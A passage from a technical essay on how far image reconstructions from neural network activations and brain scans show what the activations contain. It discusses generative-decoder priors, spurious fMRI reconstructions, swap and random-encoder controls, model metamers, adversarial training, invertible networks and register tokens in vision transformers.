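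Suppose you can tell from the activations that the image shows a car, but the car is equally likely to be red, with RGB values (255, 0, 0), or blue, (0, 0, 255). A decoder trained on squared error outputs the average, (127.5, 0, 127.5), which is purple. A generative decoder, such as one trained with a GAN term, outputs a sharp red car or a sharp blue one. Its expected squared error is higher, but its rFID may well be better, since photographs contain many red and blue cars and few purple ones.

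Neither output contains any information about the colour, though only the purple car looks odd enough to make a viewer suspicious.

A generative decoder can also get a detail right by luck. If four out of five cars in its training images are red and it always makes cars red, it will get the colour right for about 80% of similar photographs without any help from the activations. So a correct detail in one reconstruction is weak evidence that the activations hold that detail, unless the decoder also gets the less common cases right, such as blue cars.

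The inequality assumes that information about the image reaches the reconstruction only through the activations. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. One is leakage, as when the decoder's training set includes the test image. Twenty bits are enough to single out one image in a million, so a decoder that had memorised its training images could return a complete photograph from activations that held only those twenty bits. The other is selection, as when a researcher generates several reconstructions and uses the original to choose the closest one.

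### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

The clearest documented failure comes from neuroscience, where researchers try to use functional MRI to rebuild what a person is looking at. The scanner measures a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods with realistic-looking results, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. In both, a linear regression translates the voxel values into features from other models, including CLIP. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, then generates a picture from those features.

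The developers of both methods had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which pairs brain scans with photographs from COCO. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the good results there. They then tried Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. The pictures still looked realistic but matched the originals much less closely, and both methods turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic images that looked nothing like them. An older method, iCNN, applies feature inversion to a convolutional network (VGG19). It gave faithful results on both datasets, so the Deeprecon scans were good enough to decode.

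The Natural Scenes Dataset is less varied than its size suggests. It has about 30,000 brain samples per participant, but when Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the text features of the photographs, they found only about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each cluster. The training and test photographs shared these clusters, and test photographs closely resembled ones in the training set.

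Shirakawa and colleagues then tested whether the regression recovered anything about the individual photograph. They compared the features it predicted from a scan with the true features of the test photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. With CLIP features, the right photograph was almost never the closest match, while VGG19 features did moderately well. In another test, they removed a cluster of photographs, such as skiing, from the training data. For many clusters, the regression then assigned no test photographs to the right cluster.

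They call the underlying problem *output dimension collapse*. Let B hold the training scans, one per row, and let Y hold the matching image features. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, predicts the features for a new scan b as

ŷ = YᵀB(BᵀB + λI)⁻¹b = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N.

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the features of the N training photographs, and the weights m₁, m₂ and so on depend on the new scan. Every prediction is therefore a weighted sum of those features. If the training photographs showed only giraffes and airplanes, the prediction for a skier would be a blend of giraffe and airplane features, and the diffusion model would still render it as a sharp picture.

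Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, point out that a weighted sum can produce any set of features if there are enough varied training examples. But when the examples are clustered, the penalty pulls predictions towards the few directions in which the training features vary most. This fits simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, in which training on more clusters, with the same total number of examples, allowed the regression to handle clusters it hadn't seen. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

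Shirakawa and colleagues also ran the pipeline on scans from which they had removed all information about the photographs, by independently shuffling each voxel's values across the test set. They generated five images for each photograph and kept the one most similar to it. The examples they show look convincing. The original StableDiffusionReconstruction paper used the same best-of-five selection, but the Brain-Diffuser paper did not.

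Pairwise identification, a popular score, does little to expose such failures. It measures how often a reconstruction is closer to its own original than to another test image. A method that recovers only the category will pass every comparison with an image from another category and half of those within the same category. With k equally common categories, its expected score is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten.

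*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much brain data such methods need by compressing about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers before passing them to the rest of Brain-Diffuser. The reconstructions kept 75% of the original score on DreamSim (a measure of perceptual similarity), 89% on pixel correlation, 95% on CLIP similarity and 100% on SSIM.

These percentages make the 50 numbers look more informative than they are, because the method already scores fairly well on random input. But 50 numbers can hold a lot of information about an image. If each had only ten possible values, together they could distinguish 10⁵⁰ images. The experiment shows that Brain-Diffuser needs only a small part of the scan data to get most of its score, not that it makes no use of the scans.

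### Odds of 45 or 2.7

How much should a convincing picture increase our confidence that a method works? Kamitani and Shirakawa, who also worked on the study of spurious reconstructions, answer with a likelihood ratio. Let T mean that the reconstruction carries information from its target, and let C mean that it looks convincing. Observing C multiplies the odds of T by

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

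A genuine reconstruction usually looks convincing, so the numerator is often close to 1. The result therefore depends mostly on the denominator, the probability that the method produces a convincing picture when it has no information about the target.

Their illustration assumes that an uninformed generator has effectively 50 different outputs, so a single attempt looks convincing with probability 1/50, or 0.02. A genuine reconstruction looks convincing with probability 0.9 (the power). For one attempt, the ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.02 = 45.

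Now suppose the researchers make 20 attempts and show the best. The probability that an uninformed generator produces at least one convincing picture is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

so the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.33, or about 2.7. Someone who had given the method a 50% chance of being genuine should raise that to 98% after one convincing attempt, but only to 73% after seeing the best of 20. (The calculation keeps the power at 0.9, although a genuine method would also benefit from 20 attempts. Raising it to 1 increases the ratio only to about 3.)

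Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that people overrate convincing pictures because they compare them with every image that seems possible. If a viewer imagines a million possible images, a match seems to justify a ratio of 900,000. Higher resolution increases the number of images a viewer can imagine, but the generator may still have only 50 effective outputs.

None of these values was measured, and the effective number of outputs depends on who judges the pictures and how. A stricter test can make the same reconstruction much stronger evidence. In another of their illustrations, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, a ratio of only 1.06. If a judge must instead use the reconstruction to pick the original from 100 candidates, a genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90. The candidates have to resemble one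 another, though, or recovering the category would be enough.

### Exact activations, familiar test images

Several causes of the failure in brain decoding are much weaker in artificial networks. Brain scans are noisy, incomplete and expensive to collect. In a network, a researcher can read every activation exactly, reproduce the values by rerunning the image, and create a new training pair from any available image. Output dimension collapse is therefore less of a risk, although it could still affect a decoder trained on a narrow collection, such as chest scans from one hospital.

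The data-processing inequality is also less useful as a limit when the activations are exact. If no two photographs produce exactly the same activations, the activations determine the photograph completely, and I(X; A) is as high as it can be, even if changing a car from red to blue alters the activations by only a billionth. In practice, a decoder can recover a detail only if that detail changes the activations enough.

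The influence of the prior and the effect of showing only the best results both carry over. Test images also tend to resemble training images. Allakhverdov and colleagues, for example, trained their decoder on COCO photographs and validated it on more of them. Such a test can't show how much a decoder relies on what the photographs have in common.

### Swapping the activations

The most direct control is to give the decoder the activations of the wrong image. For brain decoding, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the drop in score:

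D = S(own) − S(swapped).

S(own) is the average similarity between a reconstruction and its original when the decoder receives the original's activations. S(swapped) is the average similarity to the same original when the decoder receives another image's activations. Everything else stays the same, including the generator's random numbers. If D is close to zero, the score comes almost entirely from the prior. Zhang and colleagues present this as a proposal that still needs validation, but it is easy to apply to an artificial network.

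The meaning of D depends on which activations are used as the replacement. If replacing a car's activations with a dog's lowers the score, the decoder may be using only the category. Using another car's activations instead tests whether the decoder relies on anything specific to this car. Even then, a positive D doesn't show that every detail came from the activations, because the car's position could come from them and its colour from the prior. Testing the colour requires scoring it separately. For the hospital's scans, the corresponding test would swap activations between patients with similar scans and score only the lesion of interest.

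Swapping complete sets of activations between real images suits a network better than shuffling each unit's values separately, which Shirakawa and colleagues did with voxels. Separate shuffling can create combinations of activations that no image produces, and the decoder may output nonsense for that reason alone. D would then overstate how much the decoder depends on the activations in normal use.

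As a different baseline, Mayo and colleagues replaced the brain data with random numbers and retrained the bottleneck to see what the generator produces without information from the brain. With random input, a squared-error decoder does best by outputting the average of its training images, which is a blur. A generative decoder may produce a sharp photograph from the same input, so its baseline can look far more impressive.

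### Robot frames in the wrong colours

A prior helps most with images like those the decoder learned from. Researchers can therefore reduce its influence by testing unusual images, such as abstract shapes or familiar objects in unlikely colours. Dosovitskiy and Brox, for example, recovered a blue apple from AlexNet.

*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González and Fleuret, 2026) reports a less successful case. Calvo-González and Fleuret rebuilt frames from PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, using a decoder that Zheng and colleagues had trained on ImageNet to turn DINOv2 activations into images. The rebuilt frames kept the layout but showed the robot and the block in the wrong colours. They show this with example frames rather than a measured score, and attribute the wrong colours to the difference between synthetic frames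 and natural photographs.

The layout must have come largely from the activations, because nothing in ordinary photographs would lead a decoder to put a T-shaped block in a particular place. The source of the colours is less clear. DINOv2's training encourages it to give similar outputs for differently coloured versions of an image, so its activations may contain little about colour, and the decoder could be filling in colours typical of photographs. But the activations could also contain the right colours in a form that this decoder reproduces correctly only for photographs.

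To help settle this, researchers could train a new decoder on simulated frames with randomly coloured blocks, then test it on new frames. If it recovered the colours, the activations would have to contain them, because the decoder couldn't predict random colours from its prior. If it failed, the colours might be missing from the activations or just too hard for that decoder to extract.

### Encoders that have learned nothing

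Researchers can also replace the trained encoder with one whose weights are random. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trained a decoder on the activations of an untrained convolutional network. This decoder learned faster and produced better reconstructions than one trained on the activations of a pretrained network.

*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports a similar result with feature inversion. In an untrained VGG network, the search produced a good reconstruction of a monkey picture from each of the 16 convolutional layers. Reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers still showed rough contours.

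Multiplying an image by a random square matrix scrambles the pixel values, but they can almost always be recovered because such a matrix almost always has an inverse. Setting negative values to zero loses information, but a layer with many channels can hold enough overlapping measurements to make up for much of the loss.

A good reconstruction from a trained network is therefore not evidence that training taught it to preserve images. Comparing it with a reconstruction from an untrained network helps to show what training changed. He and colleagues suggest that training for classification may discard irrelevant information and encode the rest in a way that suits classification but makes images harder to reconstruct.

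This control and the swap test different things. An untrained encoder can pass both, because its activations may determine the image even though the encoder has learned nothing about images.

### Reconstruction without a learned prior

The last control removes the decoder's knowledge of photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi's feature inversion, which used two crude penalties, came close to this. Deep Image Prior, a method by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, is a stronger alternative. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes it as a weak prior that requires no training images.

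Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the researcher adjusts an untrained image-producing network g. With f as the encoder and a as the target activations, the search looks for weights θ and an input z that minimise

‖f(g(z; θ)) − a‖².

The output g(z; θ) is the reconstruction. The researcher repeats the search for each new image. g builds its output by repeating local operations across the image, so it produces smooth regions and regular patterns more readily than static. This gives the search a general bias towards natural-looking images, but g has never processed a photograph, so it can't supply a typical wheel or face.

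Shirakawa and colleagues compared three ways of recovering an image from single layers of the 19-layer network VGG19. Adjusting pixels directly gave reasonable results up to about layer 11. Deep Image Prior extended this to layer 13, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to layer 15. These limits are approximate because they rest on how a few sample reconstructions look.

The images recovered from layer 13 show that its activations contain a good deal of visual detail, since Deep Image Prior was not trained on any photographs. Layer 15 is harder to interpret because only the trained generator produced reasonable images from that layer. The generator may have added details that the activations don't determine, but it may also have helped the search find the right image among many with nearly the same activations.

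An unusual test image, such as a blue apple, could help distinguish these explanations. If the generator mostly fills in typical details, the apple in the rebuilt image should be red or green. The apple should stay blue if the generator mostly guides the search and the activations contain the colour.

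## Does one activation pattern correspond to one image?

Calling a reconstruction "the" content of a layer assumes that activations and images correspond one to one. Researchers have found two ways this assumption fails, sometimes in the same network. Many activation patterns can lead back to the same image, in which case the exact values of the activations matter less than they seem to. It is also possible for many images to produce the same activation pattern, and then nobody can tell from the activations alone which image the network received.

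### Adding noise to the activations

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, studied the first direction. People usually take activations to represent the image that caused them. Onoo and colleagues instead take them to represent whatever a chosen method π recovers from them:

h represents s if π(h) = s.

Here h is an activation pattern, and s may be an image or a property of one, such as its category. The *readout representation* of s is the set of all patterns from which π recovers it:

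H(s) = {h : π(h) = s}.

Under this definition, a pattern that no image has ever produced can still represent an image. Activations can also misrepresent their cause, as when someone looks at a rope and reports a snake. The drawback is that what a pattern represents depends on the decoder, because two decoders may recover different things from the same activations.

*Representation size* measures how far the activations can move before the method loses the image:

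r(x) = max d(h, f(x)), over all h from which π recovers x to within a tolerance t.

The distance d is one minus the correlation coefficient. It is 0 when two patterns rise and fall together and 1 when they are unrelated. Onoo and colleagues use the same distance to compare images, with t = 0.1, so a reconstruction passes if its pixels correlate with the original's at more than 0.9. This threshold is fairly lenient, because a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variation in the pixels unexplained. A somewhat blurred copy could pass.

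For their experiment, they took 64 photographs from ImageNet and recorded the activations in several layers of VGG19, DINOv2 and CLIP. They added random noise to the activations and then used feature inversion, with Deep Image Prior, to look for a matching image. The variance of the noise needed to reach a distance c is about

σ² = Var(h) × [1/(1 − c)² − 1].

At c = 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations, but feature inversion from the lower layers of VGG19 still recovered the image to within 0.1.

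The table gives the average representation size at five depths, with the standard deviation across images. The layer sizes come from VGG19's standard design for a 224 by 224 pixel image. For the first row, Onoo and colleagues added the noise directly to the pixels, without using the network.

| Where the noise was added | Numbers in the array | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no network | 150,528 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
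| conv1_1 (first layer) | 3,211,264 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| conv3_1 | 802,816 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
| conv4_1 | 401,408 | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

An image can survive this much noise because the first layer has about 21 numbers for every pixel value, and most combinations of those numbers don't correspond to any image. Random noise therefore mostly pushes the activations towards combinations that no image can produce. The search is limited to activations that some image can produce, so it tends to settle on the nearest of these, which is usually close to the original pattern. Onoo and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy model of 100 units that respond to different positions along a line. They recovered the position from noisy activations by looking up the nearest noise-free pattern.

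Deep Image Prior explains part of the tolerance, since it can remove some noise without any network (first row). But it can't explain the much larger sizes in the first three layers, and Onoo and colleagues report that their findings also hold without it.

The tolerance mostly disappears in the deep layers. In conv5_1, which has fewer numbers than the image, the average size is well below that for raw pixels, and the standard deviation exceeds the average. DINOv2 tolerated heavy noise in its lower and middle layers, and CLIP did in its lower layers. But the CLIP inversions were unstable and often ended in an image of one colour. I suspect the search caused this, rather than the activations, because trained decoders recover recognisable images from the last layer of SigLIP, a similar image-text model.

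"Size" also suggests a region that extends equally in all directions, which the experiment doesn't show. Onoo and colleagues moved the activations in random directions. Moving them towards the activations of a different photograph would presumably lose the original much sooner.

Two further comparisons used very few images. Eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than eight that it misclassified, especially in later layers. Four images of pure noise had a size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues suggest that the size reflects how well the network has learned to handle an image. A simpler possible explanation for the noise result is that Deep Image Prior is biased against static and may be unable to reproduce it even from perfect activations. Repeating the test without the prior would help distinguish the two explanations.

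### One set of scores for almost any picture

The second direction concerns metamers. In the study of colour vision, these are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. For a network, a metamer of a reference image is a different image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer.

Small layers must have metamers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for networks that process graphs, but it is ordinary linear algebra and applies to vision models too. Let d be the number of input values, and let r be the number of independent ways in which small changes to the input affect the activations (the rank of the Jacobian matrix). Then there are

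d − r

independent directions in which a tiny change to the input leaves the activations almost unchanged. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 1,000 category scores leave at least 149,528 such directions. A pooled vector of 768 numbers leaves at least 149,760. A vision transformer's full grid of tokens can have as many numbers as the image, so it need not leave any.

We can't tell from the formula whether the changes only add faint static or turn a dog into a teapot. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that the changes can replace the entire subject of a photograph. They built an ImageNet classifier, F, that can be run backwards exactly. Its final array has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the category scores, zₛ, and the rest, zₙ, don't affect the classification. Despite this unusual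 design, its error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG19's 28.7%.

Jacobsen and colleagues then took the scores from image A and all the other numbers from image B, and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(zₛ(A), zₙ(B)).

The result looks like B but produces exactly the same scores as A. They could pair almost any picture with any set of scores this way. To check that the effect was not limited to invertible networks, they ran a gradient search on ResNet152, an ordinary classifier, and again found images with very different content and approximately the same scores.

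They call this *excessive invariance*, meaning that the scores stay the same when the image changes in ways that matter for the task. The full final array of 150,528 numbers still corresponds to exactly one image, but the 1,000 numbers that the classifier uses do not.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. It rewards scores that predict the category, so once one cue is enough, the network gains little from using others. They tested this on handwritten digits by adding a single pixel whose position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel, even though nearly all of each digit was still there.

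They also tried a different objective, which penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the category from zₙ. This cut the invertible network's error on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%. The network still got about a third of clean handwritten digits wrong, so it had hardly learned to rely on their shape.

### Metamers for whole layers

The category scores are an extreme case because there are so few of them. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for metamers throughout vision and hearing models. For images, they used feature inversion from white noise, without a penalty for unnatural images. They kept a generated image only if the model assigned it to the same category as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of randomly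 chosen natural images match each other.

If two images produce the same activations at one layer of a network like this, they also produce the same activations at every later layer, because each layer is computed only from the one before. Their activations may still differ at earlier layers.

Feather and colleagues tested five standard ImageNet classifiers and five models pretrained on larger datasets. Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and participants could recognise them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers, where many of the metamers looked like static. The models classified these images as reliably as the photographs.

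Neither the training objective nor a preference for texture seems to explain the result. Four self-supervised models, trained without category labels, also produced late-layer metamers that people could not recognise. Two other models did the same after training on images with altered textures, a method that makes networks rely more on shape.

When Feather and colleagues gave the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50 to other models, those models also mostly got the category wrong. Across 219 layers from many vision models, the metamers that people found hard to recognise tended to be hard for other models too. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore peculiar to that network, and recognising objects doesn't require discarding it.

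Each person may have metamers that others don't share, which nobody can compute without access to that person's brain activity. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) have begun to map human metamers by altering images in response to what participants can tell apart. Feather and colleagues doubt that these idiosyncrasies are unavoidable, since some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them.

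Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for images that match a photograph's activations in several networks at once. They adjusted the image for a few steps using one network, then switched to the next, and cycled through the networks repeatedly. If each network discards different information, an image that matches the photograph's activations in all of them should be less likely to look like static.

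For sets of convolutional networks, the late-layer metamers were recognisable. Lukas and colleagues tested the metamers on other networks, whose average accuracy was 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers. In most earlier experiments, late-layer accuracy was below 20%. Sets of standard vision transformers did worse, and their metamers looked neither natural nor recognisable. Transformers trained to resist adversarial changes produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

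These results concern what several networks retain jointly. An image recovered from four sets of activations may include details that no single set determines.

### Why adversarial training makes inversion cleaner

Tiny changes to an image, too small for people to notice, can make an ordinary classifier change its answer. Adversarial training reduces this weakness. For each training image x with category y, the procedure looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the altered image:

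min over w of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; w)].

ε limits the size of the change. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the activations of networks trained in this way are approximately invertible, unlike those of standard networks. They describe the training as a way of imposing a prior on the features a network learns.

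A likely reason for the difference lies in the path the search takes. In a standard network, small pixel changes can move the deep activations a long way, so a search that starts from static can reach the activations of a photograph while the image still looks like static. Now suppose that a robust network f satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

with a small value of L. If the activations of the starting image are a distance D from the target, the search must change the pixels by at least D/L. With a small L it can't succeed through changes that nobody would notice.

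But the inequality doesn't guarantee that the search ends at the right image. A network that gave the same output for every image would have L = 0, so it would be perfectly robust and impossible to invert. Robustness to small changes is therefore compatible with excessive invariance, and may even increase it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that altered the true category but not the prediction. This can happen when ε is too large. If a change smaller than ε can turn one digit into another, training teaches the network to ignore the difference.

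Feather and colleagues' later experiments support the 2019 finding, with qualifications. People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models more often than those from standard models. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Across 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust ones didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). Adversarial training therefore helps, but robustness itself doesn't seem to be the reason.

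Recognition is a weaker test than reconstruction. Participants only had to name a category, so a correct answer of "dog" doesn't show that the metamer depicts the same dog in the same place. Feather and colleagues note that late-layer metamers could differ physically from the original and still be recognisable.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, explored how much a reference image can change without changing a single unit's response. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, doesn't need gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposes images, measures the network's response, and keeps the images that best combine a response close to the unit's original one with a large distance from the reference image. That distance can be measured in pixels or in an earlier layer of the network.

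They applied this to output units that respond to categories such as "cup". Moving away from the reference in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast. Moving away in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or produced several objects. In a robust ResNet50, the images made in pixel space were typically farther from the reference than two ImageNet photographs are from each other. The unit's response fell by about a third, so the responses were similar rather than equal. A single unit also constrains the image much less than a whole layer does.

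Twenty-five participants then sorted these images into 12 categories. They recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's, but the gap shrank as the search moved to deeper stages, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. A metamer search, which tries to match a layer's activations, gives different trends because it examines images near the target, while Stretch-and-Squeeze looks for the most distant images that still produce the same response. Stretch-and-Squeeze also relies on a generator trained on natural images, so its results exclude most of the static that an unconstrained search can find.

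### How can the same activations return both a photograph and static?

A search with an image prior can recover the original photograph from activations for which an unconstrained search returns static. This is partly due to layer depth, since Onoo and colleagues had their best results in early and middle layers, where the metamers of Feather and colleagues also resemble the original. In deeper layers, the results differ because the unconstrained search accepts any image that produces the activations, while the search with a prior favors images that look natural.

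The set of images whose activations come close enough to the target includes the original photograph and may include many images of static. An unconstrained search can return any image in this set, and because it starts from static, it often returns one that still looks like static. A search with a prior looks for a natural-looking image in the set, so if all such images resemble the original, the result will too.

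Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and the only activation is p + q. If the activation is 10, the images (5, 5), (9, 1) and (2, 8) all produce it. A reconstruction method with a prior towards similar neighbouring pixels picks (5, 5). If that was the original, the reconstruction is exact, even though the activation does not constrain the difference between the pixels. If the original was (9, 1), the method still returns (5, 5), which is wrong but matches the activation exactly.

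The priors used in practice differ in how many images they rule out. Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to their search for metamers of a standard AlexNet. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained network, and much harder than photographs. Smoothness alone still allows too many images. A prior learned from photographs rules out far more, which may be why Shirakawa and colleagues could use one to reconstruct images from even the deepest layers of VGG19.

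Both results can be true of the same layer, because its activations may distinguish a photograph from nearly all other photographs but not from certain kinds of static.

The words "close enough" in the definition of S also matter, because Feather and colleagues' metamers match the target very closely but not exactly. AlexNet's treatment of colour showed that a decoder can recover details from differences in activation so small that a search can miss them. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that an image of static can produce nearly the same activations as the photograph. It doesn't prove that the layer has lost the photograph, because the exact values might still be enough to tell the two apart.

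Metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same representation, also don't settle whether activations hold pictures or labelled features. A thumbnail is a picture, yet it has metamers, because fine static added to the full-size photograph averages out when the photograph is shrunk. But a clear photograph of a dog and an image with no visible trace of one can't produce the same thumbnail. They can produce nearly the same late-layer activations, which counts against treating those activations as a reduced copy of the pixels.

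A reconstruction is therefore one of a set of images with matching activations, and the prior helps choose which one. Researchers can claim that, among images of a stated kind, these activations identify the original to within a stated error. This is a narrower claim than calling the reconstruction the content of the layer. The right kind of image depends on what someone wants to know. The contractor who receives activations from a hospital already knows that the inputs were scans, so the existence of static with matching activations doesn't protect the patients. An inspector of a driving system can't assume that every input will be an ordinary photograph. If the camera recorded static that was a close metamer of an empty road, a decoder attached to a late layer would probably display an empty road, and the inspector couldn't tell from the display that the input was static.

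## Are activations laid out like the image?

Even if only one image could produce a layer's activations, we still wouldn't know their format. If we moved each pixel in a photograph to a new place according to a fixed list, the result would look like static, but anyone with the list could restore the photograph exactly. The shuffled array would still contain all the photograph's information, but it would no longer be a picture because pixels that were neighbours would be far apart.

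Given enough pairs of shuffled and original photographs, a decoder could learn the list. Its reconstructions could then be as good as if the pixels had never been shuffled, so good reconstructions can't show that activations keep the image's layout. Whether the shuffled array is a picture in Kosslyn's functional sense depends on what reads it. A program that uses the list to look up each pixel's original neighbours treats the array as a picture, but a convolution that slides a small window over it does not, because each window contains pixels from unrelated parts of the scene.

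### A classifier that loses nothing until its last stage

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a trained example of the same gap between information and format. Their classifier splits a layer's activations into two halves, a and b, and computes the next layer as

a′ = S(b) and b′ = a + F(b).

F consists of a few convolutions with simple non-linear functions between them, and S rearranges the numbers. To go backwards, the network undoes S to get b, computes F(b) again, and subtracts it from b′ to get a, so F doesn't need an inverse.

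At some layers, S takes each block of two by two positions and stacks their values at a single position. Five such steps turn a grid of 224 by 224 positions with three numbers each into a grid of 7 by 7 with 3,072 numbers each. Both grids contain 150,528 numbers. S shuffles the values by a known rule, which Jacobsen and colleagues chose to roughly preserve the spatial order so that the next convolution doesn't mix distant neighbourhoods.

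Running the network backwards reconstructed ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three in a million, close to rounding error. The network misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 25.2% for a similar network of about the same size that can't be fully inverted. A version with about six times as many weights misclassified 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet. A good classifier therefore doesn't have to discard any information about the image before its last stage. In this network, that stage averages over the 49 positions and computes the category scores.

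Every earlier layer holds the same information, so the layers differ only in format. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over positions and trained a linear classifier on the result, using 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose with depth and ended slightly above the network's own 77%. The network gradually rearranged the information until a linear classifier could identify the category.

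They also mixed the final activations of two images in varying proportions and ran the network backwards on the mixtures. The resulting images were noisy but mostly recognisable, and some looked like intermediate stages of a rotation in three dimensions. Mixing reordered pixels would have produced a double exposure, so the final activations are more than a rearrangement of the image's pixels.

The activations also respond unevenly to changes in the image, which is easy to miss because the inverse is exact. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of the 150,528 independent directions of change account for 80% of the total response (measured as a sum of squares), and 10,000 account for 97%. Most small changes to the image barely affect the activations, and without the built-in inverse, a search or a decoder would have great trouble recovering those changes.

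### Does the grid do any work?

In a convolutional network, each value in a feature map is computed from a region centred on the corresponding part of the image. Max pooling, a common step between layers, makes the grid coarser by keeping only the largest value in each small block and discarding its exact position. The regions also grow with depth. After ten layers of three-by-three filters, even without pooling, each value depends on a region of 21 by 21 pixels. A value's position shows where its region is centred, but the value may reflect something elsewhere in that region.

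A dog's outline appears in a printed channel, like those of Allakhverdov and colleagues, whenever the channel has different values on the dog and the background. Those values could be responses to fur, brightness or the category "animal", so we can't tell from the printout alone what the channel responds to.

Those channels came from a transformer, which doesn't use its grid in the way a convolution would. Attention computes a new vector for token i as

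oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the weight wᵢⱼ depends on the contents of the two tokens. A sum has the same value in any order. If someone shuffles the tokens after the network has added the position embeddings, every token receives the same result as before, only in a different slot. The final state of the summary token doesn't change at all. The same shuffle would break a convolutional network.

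So in a standard vision transformer, the order of the tokens in the array mainly helps researchers keep track of which patch each one came from. Whatever functional space the network has must come from the position information inside the tokens and from weights that make use of it. (Some newer transformers bring positions in during the attention step instead. Shuffling makes no difference there either, provided that each token keeps its coordinates.)

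### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Even with the right coordinates attached, a token may hold little information about its own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the length, or norm, of each token vector in the largest DINOv2 model. Most lengths were below 100, but 2.37% of the tokens had lengths above 150. These long tokens tended to come from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, and began to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

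Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to compare the two groups.

| What the probe had to find | Ordinary tokens | Long tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Position in the grid, average error | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet category, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
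| Type of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The pixel error is especially informative because plain patches should be easier to rebuild than detailed ones. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to gather information about the whole image. The aircraft and car results strongly support this, but the ImageNet difference is only about three percentage points.

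The difference is small partly because the probe also did well on ordinary tokens. From one ordinary token chosen at random, it could identify the correct one of 1,000 categories about two thirds of the time. Many of those tokens probably came from patches on the object. But attention mixes information from other tokens into every token, so they may also carry information about the rest of the scene.

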